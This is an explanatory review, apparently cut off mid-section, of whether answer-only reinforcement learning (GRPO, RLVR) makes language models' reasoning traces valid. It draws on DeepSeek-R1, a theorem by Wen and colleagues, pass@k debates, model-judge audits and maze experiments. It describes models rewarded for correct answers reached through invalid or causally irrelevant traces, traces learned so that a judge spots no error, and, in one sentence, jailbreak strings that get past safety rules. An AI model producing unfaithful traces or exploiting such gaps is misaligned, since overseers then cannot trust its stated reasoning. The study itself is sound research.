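# Does training reasoning models to reach and check correct answers make their reasoning sound?

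## How reasoning models are trained, and what sound reasoning means

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. On a competition algebra problem, it may write thousands of words, including false starts and rechecks, before it gives a single number. Researchers call these steps a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This has greatly raised scores in mathematics and programming. But because the program checks only the final answer, higher scores don't show that the reasoning is sound.

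A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token passes through a fixed number of layers of computation. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that some computations do not fit in one such pass, such as a search that has to run until it finds something. Writing partial results into the text gets around this limit because the model can use them when it computes the next token. A trace can therefore help produce the answer, but it doesn't have to. The model writes one even when it could have answered in a single pass, because the training format requires it.

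### Training on an answer reward

The best-documented example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek took a base model that had learned to predict text from web pages and e-books and trained it with reinforcement learning, skipping the usual first stage in which a model imitates worked solutions. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward had only two parts, weighted equally, one for an answer that passed an automatic check and one for putting the reasoning inside its tags. DeepSeek describes the reward as working "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself".

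The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature*, lists the reasoning questions: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 in logic. In mathematics, a program scores the model's answer 1 if it matches a reference answer and 0 if it does not. DeepSeek left out proofs "because it is difficult to determine their correctness", so the mathematics set contains no problems whose answer is itself an argument.

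An answer reward is one that depends only on whether the final answer passes such a check. Training on one is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as giving a positive reward for a correct output and 0 otherwise. The name is easy to misread because "verifiable" describes the answer, not the steps.

To turn ones and zeros into changes in the model, DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from its earlier paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One round goes like this:

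1. The model writes a group of responses to the same question (16 of them, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero).
2. A program gives each response a reward.
3. A formula converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the response lies above or below its group.
4. An update pushes up the probability of the responses with a positive advantage and pushes down the rest, harder where the advantage is larger.

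For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

and the update increases the average over the group of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D_{KL}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of the response under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Clipping limits how much changing that ratio can improve the objective in one round, and the last term penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. Only $A_i$ carries information about whether the response was good, and it comes entirely from the reward.

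*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a small example with five responses, three of them correct. The group mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation works out at about 0.49, so each correct response has an advantage of +0.82 and each wrong one −1.22. More generally, if a fraction $p$ of the group is correct, a correct response has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. A lone success among 16 therefore scores about +3.87, a far stronger push than a success on an easy question, and it makes no difference whether the success came from an insight or a lucky guess. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect beyond the drift penalty. (The format reward drops out in the same way once every response uses the tags.)

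*DeepSeekMath* assigns the same advantage to every token in a response. *SAEPO* (2026) describes this as still typical of training on outcomes and identifies a drawback, which is that it "does not distinguish the contributions of individual tokens". In a response of 5,000 tokens that ends correctly, the decisive line, a wrong turn that the model later dropped and a pointless recheck all receive the same advantage. Training can still shape the steps, but only through averages over many questions, as steps that appear more often in correct responses than in wrong ones become more common. How far this averaging favours sound steps is disputed.

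### Where the checking comes from

In the standard recipe for training reasoning models, no part of the reward grades individual steps or checks, although a common belief is that training teaches models to verify their steps. Training reinforces "wait, let me verify" when the response ends in a correct answer and suppresses it when the response ends in a wrong one. Any real verification that follows the phrase affects the reward only if it changes the answer.

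DeepSeek counted ten words in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent over training. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000 of 10,400. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes this as self-verification that developed spontaneously, without explicit instruction. The model was indeed not explicitly told to check its work, but a word count is weak evidence that it did so successfully. The list also includes "but" and "however", which have many other uses. Responses also grew longer throughout training, with a jump at step 8,200 when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length, so some of the rise is probably just due to more text.

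In DeepSeek's own showcase example, an intermediate version of the model reconsiders its work, but the excerpt doesn't show it finding a mistake. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$, with $a > 1$. The model squares both sides twice and gets $x^4 - 2ax^2 - x + (a^2 - a) = 0$. A little later it writes "Wait, wait", announces an "aha moment" and starts again. But the quartic is correct, and the new attempt begins with the same squaring. The second pass may have been more careful about false roots, which squaring can introduce.

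The phrases had a source in the base model's training data. According to the *Nature* supplement, its web text already included many reasoning traces, and reinforcement learning could pick out the useful patterns. For DeepSeek-R1, the model that followed R1-Zero, DeepSeek added a step before reinforcement learning. It fine-tuned the model on thousands of example traces, preferring ones that include reflection and verification. DeepSeek took these examples from R1-Zero's output, kept those with a correct final answer and a readable format, and had a mixture of people and language models rewrite them in a conversational first person. Human annotators then reviewed the rewritten examples for quality. R1 therefore did learn to write checks by imitation. The supplement warns that the vivid style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that the style "primarily" reflects "DeepSeek-engineered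 heuristics". Scientific American, in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, reported that the team had toned down its anthropomorphic descriptions of the model after comments from peer reviewers.

Answer-checking remains common. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls RLVR "widely adopted", and DeepSeek still used GRPO for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), training a separate expert model for each domain and then merging them into one. The V4 experts learned from reward models fitted to each domain's criteria of success, so a newer pipeline may reward more than a matching answer. Some developers add a process reward, which depends on the quality of the steps. For example, a second model can score the reasoning against a list of criteria. *Genesis* (2026) notes that this can distinguish correct answers with flawed reasoning from those with good reasoning. A reward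 based only on the answer gives both a score of 1. DeepSeek decided against step graders for R1, arguing that it is hard to judge whether a single step is correct and that models learn to exploit a grader that is itself a model.

### Correct, valid and causally important

Someone who asks whether a model "really reasoned" its way to an answer may be asking whether the answer is correct, whether the trace is valid, or how much the answer depends on the trace the model wrote. A trace is valid, or its reasoning sound, if its steps follow from the problem and from earlier steps and together justify the answer. The degree to which the answer depends on the trace is the trace's causal importance.

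Crossing out the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the step is invalid because the 6s are digits, not factors. A valid trace would divide 16 and 64 by 16. Crossing out the 2s in 12/24 also gives 1/4, but the correct answer is 1/2. For simplicity, the table treats causal importance as a yes-or-no matter.

| What the model does | Answer correct? | Trace valid? | Answer depends on trace? |
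|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifies 16/64 by dividing top and bottom by 16, and takes its answer from that line | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and takes its answer from what is left | Yes | No | Yes |
| Has memorised 16/64 = 1/4, and writes out the division by 16 anyway | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has memorised 16/64 = 1/4, and writes out the cancelled sixes | Yes | No | No |
| Cancels the 2s in 12/24 and takes its answer from what is left | No | No | Yes |

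An answer reward assigns 1 to each of the first four rows and 0 to the last.

A valid trace can still come with a wrong answer. If the question is consistent and every step follows, the steps cannot lead to a false conclusion, but the model can make a mistake after the last step, for example by deriving 1/4 and then entering 1/14 as its answer. Each step is then valid, but the trace as a whole does not justify the answer given. A valid trace can also go unrewarded because the reference answer has a misprint.

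A careful reader can judge whether reasoning is valid by reading it, but measuring its causal importance takes an experiment, because the second and fourth rows of the table can contain exactly the same words. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a trace short at successive points, force the model to answer there, and measure how much the probability of its final answer changes. If it hardly changes, the model had in effect settled on the answer before writing the steps. They also point out that a model can write detailed, easily checked steps that don't affect its answer, and can depend heavily on steps too vague for anyone else to follow.

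Nwadike and colleagues make a similar distinction. They propose evaluating validity separately from faithfulness, which is roughly whether the trace reflects how the model got its answer. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A model either learned the answer, "appeal to ignorance", from its training text or did not, so even flawless logic written before the answer would play no part in producing it.

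### Abandoned steps and supporting steps

Long traces are harder to assess than a tidy textbook solution because they include attempts that the model abandons. The *Nature* supplement notes that as outputs get longer, early content "may later be revised or contradicted". Suppose a model writes 16/64 = 1/6, rejects this because six times 16 is 96, and then divides top and bottom by 16 to get 1/4. The false equation is an error in an abandoned attempt, since the argument for 1/4 does not use it. Cancelling the sixes to get 1/4, however, is an error in a supporting step, because without it nothing justifies the answer.

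An error makes a trace invalid only if the answer depends on it. A grader that counts every false line will therefore mark traces as invalid even when the model properly corrected its mistake. If a grader reads only a cleaned-up summary, it can accept an invalid trace, because the summary may leave out the bad step that led to the answer.

Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose the model cancels the sixes in 16/64, gets 1/4, and then checks the result by multiplying: 64 × 1/4 = 16. The multiplication fully justifies the answer on its own, so the recheck supplies the argument that the first attempt lacked. If the model withdraws the cancellation, or treats it as a guess to test, the trace is sound. If the model keeps the cancellation as a reason, the trace still contains a false rule, and a strict reader would mark it down even though the answer has good support. A recheck that merely repeats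 "the sixes cancel, so 1/4 is confirmed" may look diligent but adds no support.

### Three views of what the reward does

The first view is that answer rewards favour sound reasoning, because sound steps reach correct answers more reliably than unsound ones, so training reinforces them more. A theorem supports this view, and the title *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) states it almost in full. The second view, which Yu and colleagues put in their title, is that answer rewards do not constrain the steps, because any trace that ends in the right answer earns the same reward whether or not its steps are valid or contributed to the answer. The third view is that a model becomes a reliable judge of its own solutions only if training separately rewards it for judging them correctly.

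## The view that rewarding correct answers favours sound reasoning

The theorem behind the first view comes from Xumeng Wen, Zihan Liu, Shun Zheng and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research Asia. They posted *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* in June 2025 and revised it that October.

### The theorem and its proof

For a given question, let $p$ be the fraction of a model's traces that are valid, $\alpha$ the probability that a valid trace ends in the correct answer, and $\beta$ the probability that an invalid one does. Wen and colleagues' main assumption is that $\alpha > \beta$. They call this the Logic Prior, because they believe a model picks up enough knowledge and logic before reinforcement learning to make it true. They also assume that each group of traces contains both right and wrong answers, and is large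 enough for its mean and standard deviation to be close to their true values. Their theorem is that, under these assumptions, GRPO gives valid traces a positive advantage on average and invalid traces a negative one.

The proof is short. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so a valid trace earns $\alpha$ on average and an invalid trace earns $\beta$. The average reward of the group is

$$\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$$

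which lies between $\beta$ and $\alpha$. Putting this mean and the standard deviation $\sigma$ into GRPO's formula for the advantage gives

$$E[A \mid \text{valid}] = \frac{\alpha - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

$$E[A \mid \text{invalid}] = \frac{\beta - \mu}{\sigma} = -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

Since $\alpha > \beta$, the first is positive and the second is negative, so GRPO should raise $p$ from one round to the next. If every valid trace led to the right answer and no invalid trace did, rewarding right answers would be the same as rewarding valid reasoning.

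Suppose 30% of traces are valid, with $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The mean reward is 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41. Because each reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.41 \times 0.59}$, or about 0.49. On average, 100 responses divide as follows.

| Trace | Answer | Responses | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Correct | 27 | +1.20 |
| Valid | Wrong | 3 | −0.83 |
| Invalid | Correct | 14 | +1.20 |
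| Invalid | Wrong | 56 | −0.83 |

The 30 valid traces have an average advantage of about +1.00 and the 70 invalid ones about −0.43, as the theorem predicts. But 14 of the 41 rewarded traces (34%) are invalid, and each gets the same +1.20 advantage as a rewarded valid trace. Training also discourages the three valid traces that ended in a slip as strongly as it discourages invalid traces with wrong answers.

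### A tendency across many samples

The theorem is about averages, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular correct answer has a valid trace behind it. In the example, a correct answer has a 66% chance of coming from a valid trace. If training raised the valid share to 90% and left $\alpha$ and $\beta$ unchanged, that chance would be about 98%. Small groups also add noise. With the example's original numbers, invalid successes outnumber valid ones in roughly 15% of groups of 16, and in those groups most of the positive reinforcement goes to bad reasoning.

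The last step of the proof, from advantages to probabilities, is less rigorous than the algebra before it. GRPO reinforces individual responses, so a response the model samples more often can be reinforced more often. Suppose the 14 invalid successes are all one shortcut, repeated word for word, while the 27 valid successes are all different. In a toy model that keeps a separate score for every response, the shortcut is reinforced 14 times and each valid solution once. The share of valid traces can then fall even though their average advantage is positive. A real network doesn't keep separate scores, and reinforcing one valid solution probably makes similar ones more likely. The effect should therefore be weaker in practice, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

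The algebra also applies to any property besides validity that correlates with correct answers. The June 2025 version of the paper used it to explain why traces get longer during training. If long traces succeed more often than short ones, GRPO favours length. In the same way, a habit can spread because it accompanies good reasoning, even if it doesn't contribute to it.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that $\alpha > \beta$ can fail, for instance where a shortcut succeeds more often than valid reasoning, and that training would then reinforce the shortcut. They suspect that something like this explains DeepSeek-R1-Zero's poor readability and language mixing. They also note that the theorem covers only the questions used in training, so they had to test whether better reasoning carries over to new ones.

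### The challenge from repeated sampling

When they ran those tests, there was already a prominent result that seemed to point the other way. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, had asked in April 2025 whether training gives a model any ability that its base model lacks. Their measure was pass@k, the proportion of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses has the right answer. If $c$ of $n$ responses to a problem are correct, the standard estimate for that problem is

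$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At a large $k$ the measure is closer to what the model can do at all, given enough tries.

Across several model families and benchmarks, trained models scored higher at $k = 1$, but base models overtook them as $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at $k = 128$. In one controlled run, Yue and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 2,000 Omni-MATH competition problems. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, an easier benchmark.

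| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, during which pass@256 hardly changed. Coverage fell later, as accuracy rose a few more points. Another algorithm in the same comparison, Reinforce++, finished slightly above the base model at $k = 256$ on both test sets, so the narrowing isn't universal even in this paper's results.

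Yue and colleagues concluded that training changes the probabilities of reasoning paths that the base model already has. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a US school competition, the base model solved 23 with repeated sampling. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 consecutive programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model did not, and failed four that the base model solved. Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's responses, and found them typical of the base model's more probable output, although they tested only two problems. In contrast, fine-tuning a model on traces from a stronger one raised its pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, at every k.

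*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof by Davis and Recht that no algorithm in this family can make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer.

None of this contradicts the theorem. If a base model writes a valid solution once in a hundred tries and the trained model writes it 60 times in a hundred, training has favoured sound reasoning without adding any that was new. The theorem predicts this kind of reweighting. But whether the paths that gain probability are valid still matters for the first view, and pass@k can't show that because it depends only on answers.

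### Counting only approved traces

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked numbers from this range at random would have about a 64% chance of answering a given problem correctly at least once in 1,024 tries. A language model's guesses are better than random, so a high pass@1024 on this exam is weak evidence that a model can solve the problems.

Wen and colleagues found an example of flawed reasoning reaching a correct answer in Qwen2.5-32B, the base model they studied. An AIME 2024 problem concerns rhombuses whose corners lie on the hyperbola $x^2/20 - y^2/24 = 1$ and whose diagonals cross at the origin. It asks for the greatest number that is less than $BD^2$, the square of one diagonal, for every such rhombus. The model wrongly assumed that the rhombus must be a square, which would give 960 if worked out correctly. It then misplaced a corner, which halved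 the result to 480, the correct answer.

To exclude such cases, Wen and colleagues introduced CoT-Pass@K, which uses the same formula as pass@k but counts a response as a success only if its answer is correct and its trace is valid. There were too many traces for a person to read, so they used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, instructed to look for missing steps and errors in calculation, logic and concepts. It judged each trace three times, and they reported results for traces that passed at least once, at least twice and all three times.

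They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it on 17,000 mathematics problems with a variant of GRPO. The base model caught up on plain pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had reported, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, at every $K$ up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 exam, which took place after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the solutions.

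On MATH-500 and AMC23, an easier competition set, there was little or no gap at large $K$, probably because the base model already solves most of those problems properly within a few tries (or remembers them). There was no improvement on Minerva either. Wen and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between Minerva, which has many physics problems and free-form answers, and the training problems, which all had whole-number answers. These explanations are plausible, but the main evidence in mathematics is then two exams of 30 problems each.

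Yue and colleagues also worried about lucky guesses and had read traces by hand. They took problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its tries and checked whether at least one of its correct responses had a valid trace. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, at least one did for 24 of 25 problems with the base model and 23 of 25 with the trained model. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. If a base model has a valid trace for nearly every problem it answers correctly, its pass@k and CoT-Pass@K should differ little at the largest $K$.

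The two results conflict less than they seem to. Before the AIME check, Yue and colleagues removed the problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, which cut the set from 30 to 18. This removed many cases where guessing would inflate the score. Their models were also smaller, and six problems is a tiny sample. But human readers are probably better judges than an 8-billion-parameter model, and of the two checks, only the one by Yue and colleagues doesn't depend on such a model.

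Wen and colleagues name their reliance on a model judge as a key limitation. The hand checks they describe focused on correct answers whose reasoning traces the judge had rejected, and the results supported those rejections. These checks provide little evidence about how many flawed traces the judge accepted. Running the judge three times helps with random errors, but the same model is likely to repeat its systematic ones.

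*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, September 2026) tested the CoT-Pass@K metric with deliberately damaged solutions. The original judge accepted 90% of untouched solutions, 92% of those with one number altered in the middle of the trace, and 71% of those whose final answer had been replaced with a wrong one. With a newer judge, the average difference between pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 was 19.7 points for Qwen2.5-generation models but only 4.1 for newer models. For newer models, the metric therefore adds little to checking answers alone.

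This weakens the case from CoT-Pass@K but doesn't refute it. Altering one number creates a subtle error, and the judge did catch the false square in the rhombus problem. The metric also separates the older models, including the base model that Wen and colleagues used, and four judges gave similar average differences there. Judges reject those base models' traces more often, and invalid reasoning is the obvious candidate explanation. But Wen and colleagues also describe their result more cautiously, saying that the model learned to write traces in which this judge can't identify an error. That is compatible with better reasoning, but also with errors that are harder to spot.

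Programming doesn't need the judge, because a program that passes a good set of tests is unlikely to be a lucky guess, but the two groups got different results. Yue and colleagues tested two trained coding models and saw the same crossover as in mathematics. Wen and colleagues tested AceReason-Nemotron-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B, both trained further from a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, and found that both still outperformed that model on recent problems at 1,024 tries. Skywork's mathematics model showed no clear gap at large $K$, even on CoT-Pass@K. Whether training widens the range of problems a model can solve seems to depend on the starting model, the training recipe and the subject.

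### Replies from 2026

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. Training typically samples about eight responses to a question. If one is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at $1 - (7/8)^{256}$, or effectively 1. More training on that question can't raise pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on a few solutions. In their run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, going from 5 passes through the data to 20 raised average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

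Chen and colleagues then tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries. Some became solvable early in training, while a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. When they updated the model only on questions for which none of the eight responses was correct, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. A refined version of the method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more of the 30 problems.

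This is decent evidence that the overall decline does not prove that nothing new was learned. It does not show whether the reasoning steps were valid, because Chen and colleagues graded only answers and counted a response as correct if any of its boxed answers matched. Their updates on unsolved questions also differ from those in the theorem. With no correct response to reinforce, the updates can only make the wrong responses less likely, whereas standard GRPO would give the whole group an advantage of zero.

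*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) starts from that gap in standard training. It argues that a model most needs new reasoning on problems where none of its responses are correct, but gets no signal from them, and that a curriculum can move the boundary of what the model can solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) locates the losses in borderline problems, which the base model rarely solves. During training, the model can settle on a wrong kind of solution before it samples the rare correct one. The theorem's large-group assumption fails here in practice, since a small sample can miss the valid traces.

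*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also supports the reweighting view. It examined how models internally represent errors in arithmetic reasoning and concluded that training changes the distribution of final outputs but leaves those representations largely unchanged. Again, a model whose outputs shift in this way could still write valid steps more often.

### Saturated answers and flawed traces

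The most direct evidence on the theorem comes from examining traces during training. Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training of Qwen2.5-32B and reached about 44% on AIME 2024, compared with 50% in the original run. For each question, they recorded the fraction of responses with a correct answer and, among those, the fraction whose trace the judge accepted.

Both fractions rose from the start. On AIME 2024, which was not in the training data, the share of responses with both a correct answer and an accepted trace rose noticeably within 20 steps. If the judge is roughly accurate, this matches the theorem's prediction and shows some transfer to new problems. On hard training questions, though, correct answers increased faster than accepted traces.

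Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned the base model on traces from different stages of the run. Later traces produced better models, and fine-tuning on the finished DAPO model's traces nearly reproduced its accuracy. But among the traces that the judge had marked as flawed, later ones also produced better models. Wen and colleagues take this to mean that even the flawed traces had improved overall, which may well be true. The result also means that a trace's value as training data is a poor test of whether its steps are valid.

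The curves show the process stalling on questions the model has fully learned. After 400 steps, the model answered most of these training questions correctly almost every time, yet for the median question the judge accepted only about 70% of the traces behind those correct answers. Some of the rejections may be mistakes, since the judge also rejected 10% of the untouched solutions in the 2026 audit. If most of the rejections are justified, flawed traces on these questions must also reach the correct answer nearly every time, which means that $\beta$ in the theorem has risen close to 1. Wen and colleagues had expected $\beta$ to fall as training removed false beliefs and spurious shortcuts.

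The theorem holds even if $\alpha$ is only slightly larger than $\beta$, but the training signal is then very weak. With 70% valid traces, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.95$, nearly four in five groups of 16 would contain only correct answers. Every advantage in those groups is zero, so they provide no signal favouring valid traces over flawed ones.

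## The view that answer rewards leave the steps free

An answer reward gives full credit to a flawed trace if the answer is correct. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues at Arizona State University (2026) take this as a reason to stop reading traces as reasoning. They prefer the neutral term "intermediate tokens", because calling the tokens a "reasoning trace" presupposes that they are reasoning, which the group disputes.

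### Useful text need not be a valid derivation

Their argument starts from what training selects. GRPO makes a trace more likely if a correct answer follows it, so over time it favours text that helps this particular model produce correct answers. A valid derivation may be such text, but other text may help too. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest thinking of the trace as an addition to the prompt that the model learns to write for itself. For a task $T$, an addition $PA$ is useful if

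$$P(\text{output for } T + PA \text{ solves } T) > P(\text{output for } T \text{ solves } T)$$

and nothing in this inequality refers to what $PA$ means to a reader. Gibberish can already change how a model behaves. In some "jailbreaks", for example, a meaningless string added to a request gets the model to ignore its safety rules. They call the idea speculative, and the rest of their case doesn't depend on it.

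Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that a trace's resemblance to human thought isn't evidence that the model reasons that way. Traces are full of "hmm", "wait" and "aha", but models learn from human writing and might use these words whether or not they reflect how the model reaches its answers. A person says "aha" after a change of mind, and the paper argues that a model has no comparable state, since its next pass differs from the previous one only in having one more token to read. That difference doesn't rule out a comparable state, because the computation that produced "aha" could have detected an error in the earlier text. But the word alone doesn't show that it did, so the broader point about resemblance still holds.

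Kambhampati and colleagues worry that the resemblance misleads people. In one of their studies, people who couldn't check a model's answer were more willing to accept it after seeing the trace or a summary, even when the answer was wrong. In another, DeepSeek-R1's long traces worked best for training smaller models, yet readers rated them the least interpretable. The group therefore recommends checking the solution itself, ideally with an outside program.

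Their claim excludes the messages that a model sends to external tools, which the tools must be able to process. They accept that traces can have meaning, and say only that "they don't necessarily have to". This is compatible with the theorem that answer rewards favour valid traces on average. The practical disagreement is about how closely a trace's usefulness is related to its validity, which is hard to settle with R1's traces because they are long and ambiguous. The group therefore trained small models in artificial domains where a program can check every step.

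### Searching mazes

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example included a log of a search by A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of cells to explore next and scores each by the steps taken to reach it plus an estimate of the steps left. It repeatedly moves the lowest-scoring cell to a closed list and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list, until it moves the goal to the closed list. The log records each operation as "create" or "close", followed by the cell's coordinates and the two numbers that make up its score.

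A checking program replays the model's trace using its own open and closed lists. It rejects the trace if, for example, the model closes a cell that isn't on the open list, enters a wall, or gives a final path that doesn't match the search.

The models had about 380 million parameters and started from random weights. Each trained on 500,000 mazes with valid search traces. One used loop-free mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm, and the other used grids with randomly placed walls. On new mazes of the kind it trained on, the Wilson model found a correct path 79.9% of the time, and over 97% of those paths came with a valid trace. The random-wall model found a correct path 56.2% of the time, and 81.1% of those paths came with a valid trace. The rest came with traces that broke the search rules, although the model had trained only on valid ones.

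Correct paths were less likely to have valid traces when the searches were longer. Another Wilson model was trained on 50,000 mazes with search logs of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, 87.9% of its correct paths had valid traces. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens of search, 51.8% did, and accuracy fell from 67.8% to 16.2%.

Valmeekam and colleagues then swapped the traces, pairing each maze and its correct path with a search log from a different maze. The resulting models never wrote a valid trace. Yet the Wilson version found 83.3% of paths, compared with 79.9% for the model trained on valid traces and 10.0% for one trained on paths alone. The random-wall version found 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the one trained on valid traces.

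*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) distinguishes two explanations of why intermediate tokens help. The model may use the facts and values written in them, or each extra token may give it more computation before it has to answer. A log from an unrelated maze contains no useful facts about the maze being solved, so the gain from 10% to 83% fits the second explanation much better.

The error counts suggest a reason why swapped traces did better than valid ones. Across five test sets, 31% of the random-wall model's traces didn't parse, compared with 4% for its swapped counterpart. An A* log can run to thousands of tokens, and a mistake in it can mislead a model that relies on it. A model that has learned to ignore its log probably avoids this problem.

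The effect was much weaker in a pretrained model. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes, and it solved at least 98% of new Wilson mazes whether the training data had valid traces, swapped traces or none. On mazes with long corridors, it scored 99.3% after training with valid traces, 78.2% with none and 76.6% with swapped ones. On cave-like mazes, training without traces worked best. They describe these results as largely consistent with the main experiment, because training on swapped traces raised the model's score on Wilson mazes far above its original 1.3%. But training without traces did too, so these results give no sign that irrelevant traces helped.

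### Reinforcement learning on the maze models

All the training described so far was imitation. The 2026 journal version also reports results after Valmeekam and colleagues continued training with GRPO on 10,000 more mazes. The last column below shows the share of all test mazes with both a correct path and a valid trace, calculated by multiplying the previous two columns.

| Model, tested on its own kind of maze | Checkpoint | Correct path | Valid trace, if path correct | Both |
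|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 0 | 79.9% | 97.1% | 77.6% |
| Wilson | 70 | 88.9% | 97.9% | 87.0% |
| Wilson | 140 | 89.6% | 98.2% | 88.0% |
| Random walls | 0 | 56.2% | 81.1% | 45.6% |
| Random walls | 70 | 82.4% | 65.3% | 53.8% |
| Random walls | 140 | 89.1% | 43.4% | 38.7% |

The Wilson model behaved as the first view predicts, solving more mazes with valid searches. The random-wall model did the same for the first half of training, but then its number of valid searches fell, ending lower than at the start even though it solved many more mazes. Newly solved mazes with bad traces would leave the last column unchanged, so they can't explain this drop by themselves.

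This is a problem for the first view, because valid traces became less common even though they were more likely than invalid ones to lead to a correct path throughout training, and much more likely at the start. The checker requires the path to match the search, so a valid trace nearly always comes with a correct path. On that assumption, invalid traces led to a correct path roughly 20% of the time before GRPO and 80% afterwards.

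Across all test sets, the share of traces that failed to parse fell from 31% to 22%, while the share whose first error was closing a cell that wasn't on the open list rose from 18% to 40%. The traces became better formed but recorded A* less accurately. Some of these errors may be minor omissions in bookkeeping. The checker also stops at the first error, so the counts don't show how badly the rest of the search went.

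GRPO's effect on validity seems to depend on the mix of valid and swapped traces a model learned from beforehand. When a quarter of the traces were swapped, GRPO raised validity among correct Wilson paths from 84.9% to 91.9%. When three quarters were swapped, it lowered validity from 30.3% to 13.2%. Accuracy rose by at least 17 points in both cases. The Wilson model that had learned only from swapped traces reached 99.5% accuracy with no valid traces.

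### School mathematics with known dependencies

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, moved the test to mathematics. They used iGSM, a generator of school-style word problems created by Ye and colleagues, who had earlier trained small models on these problems and concluded that the models learn to reason and plan.

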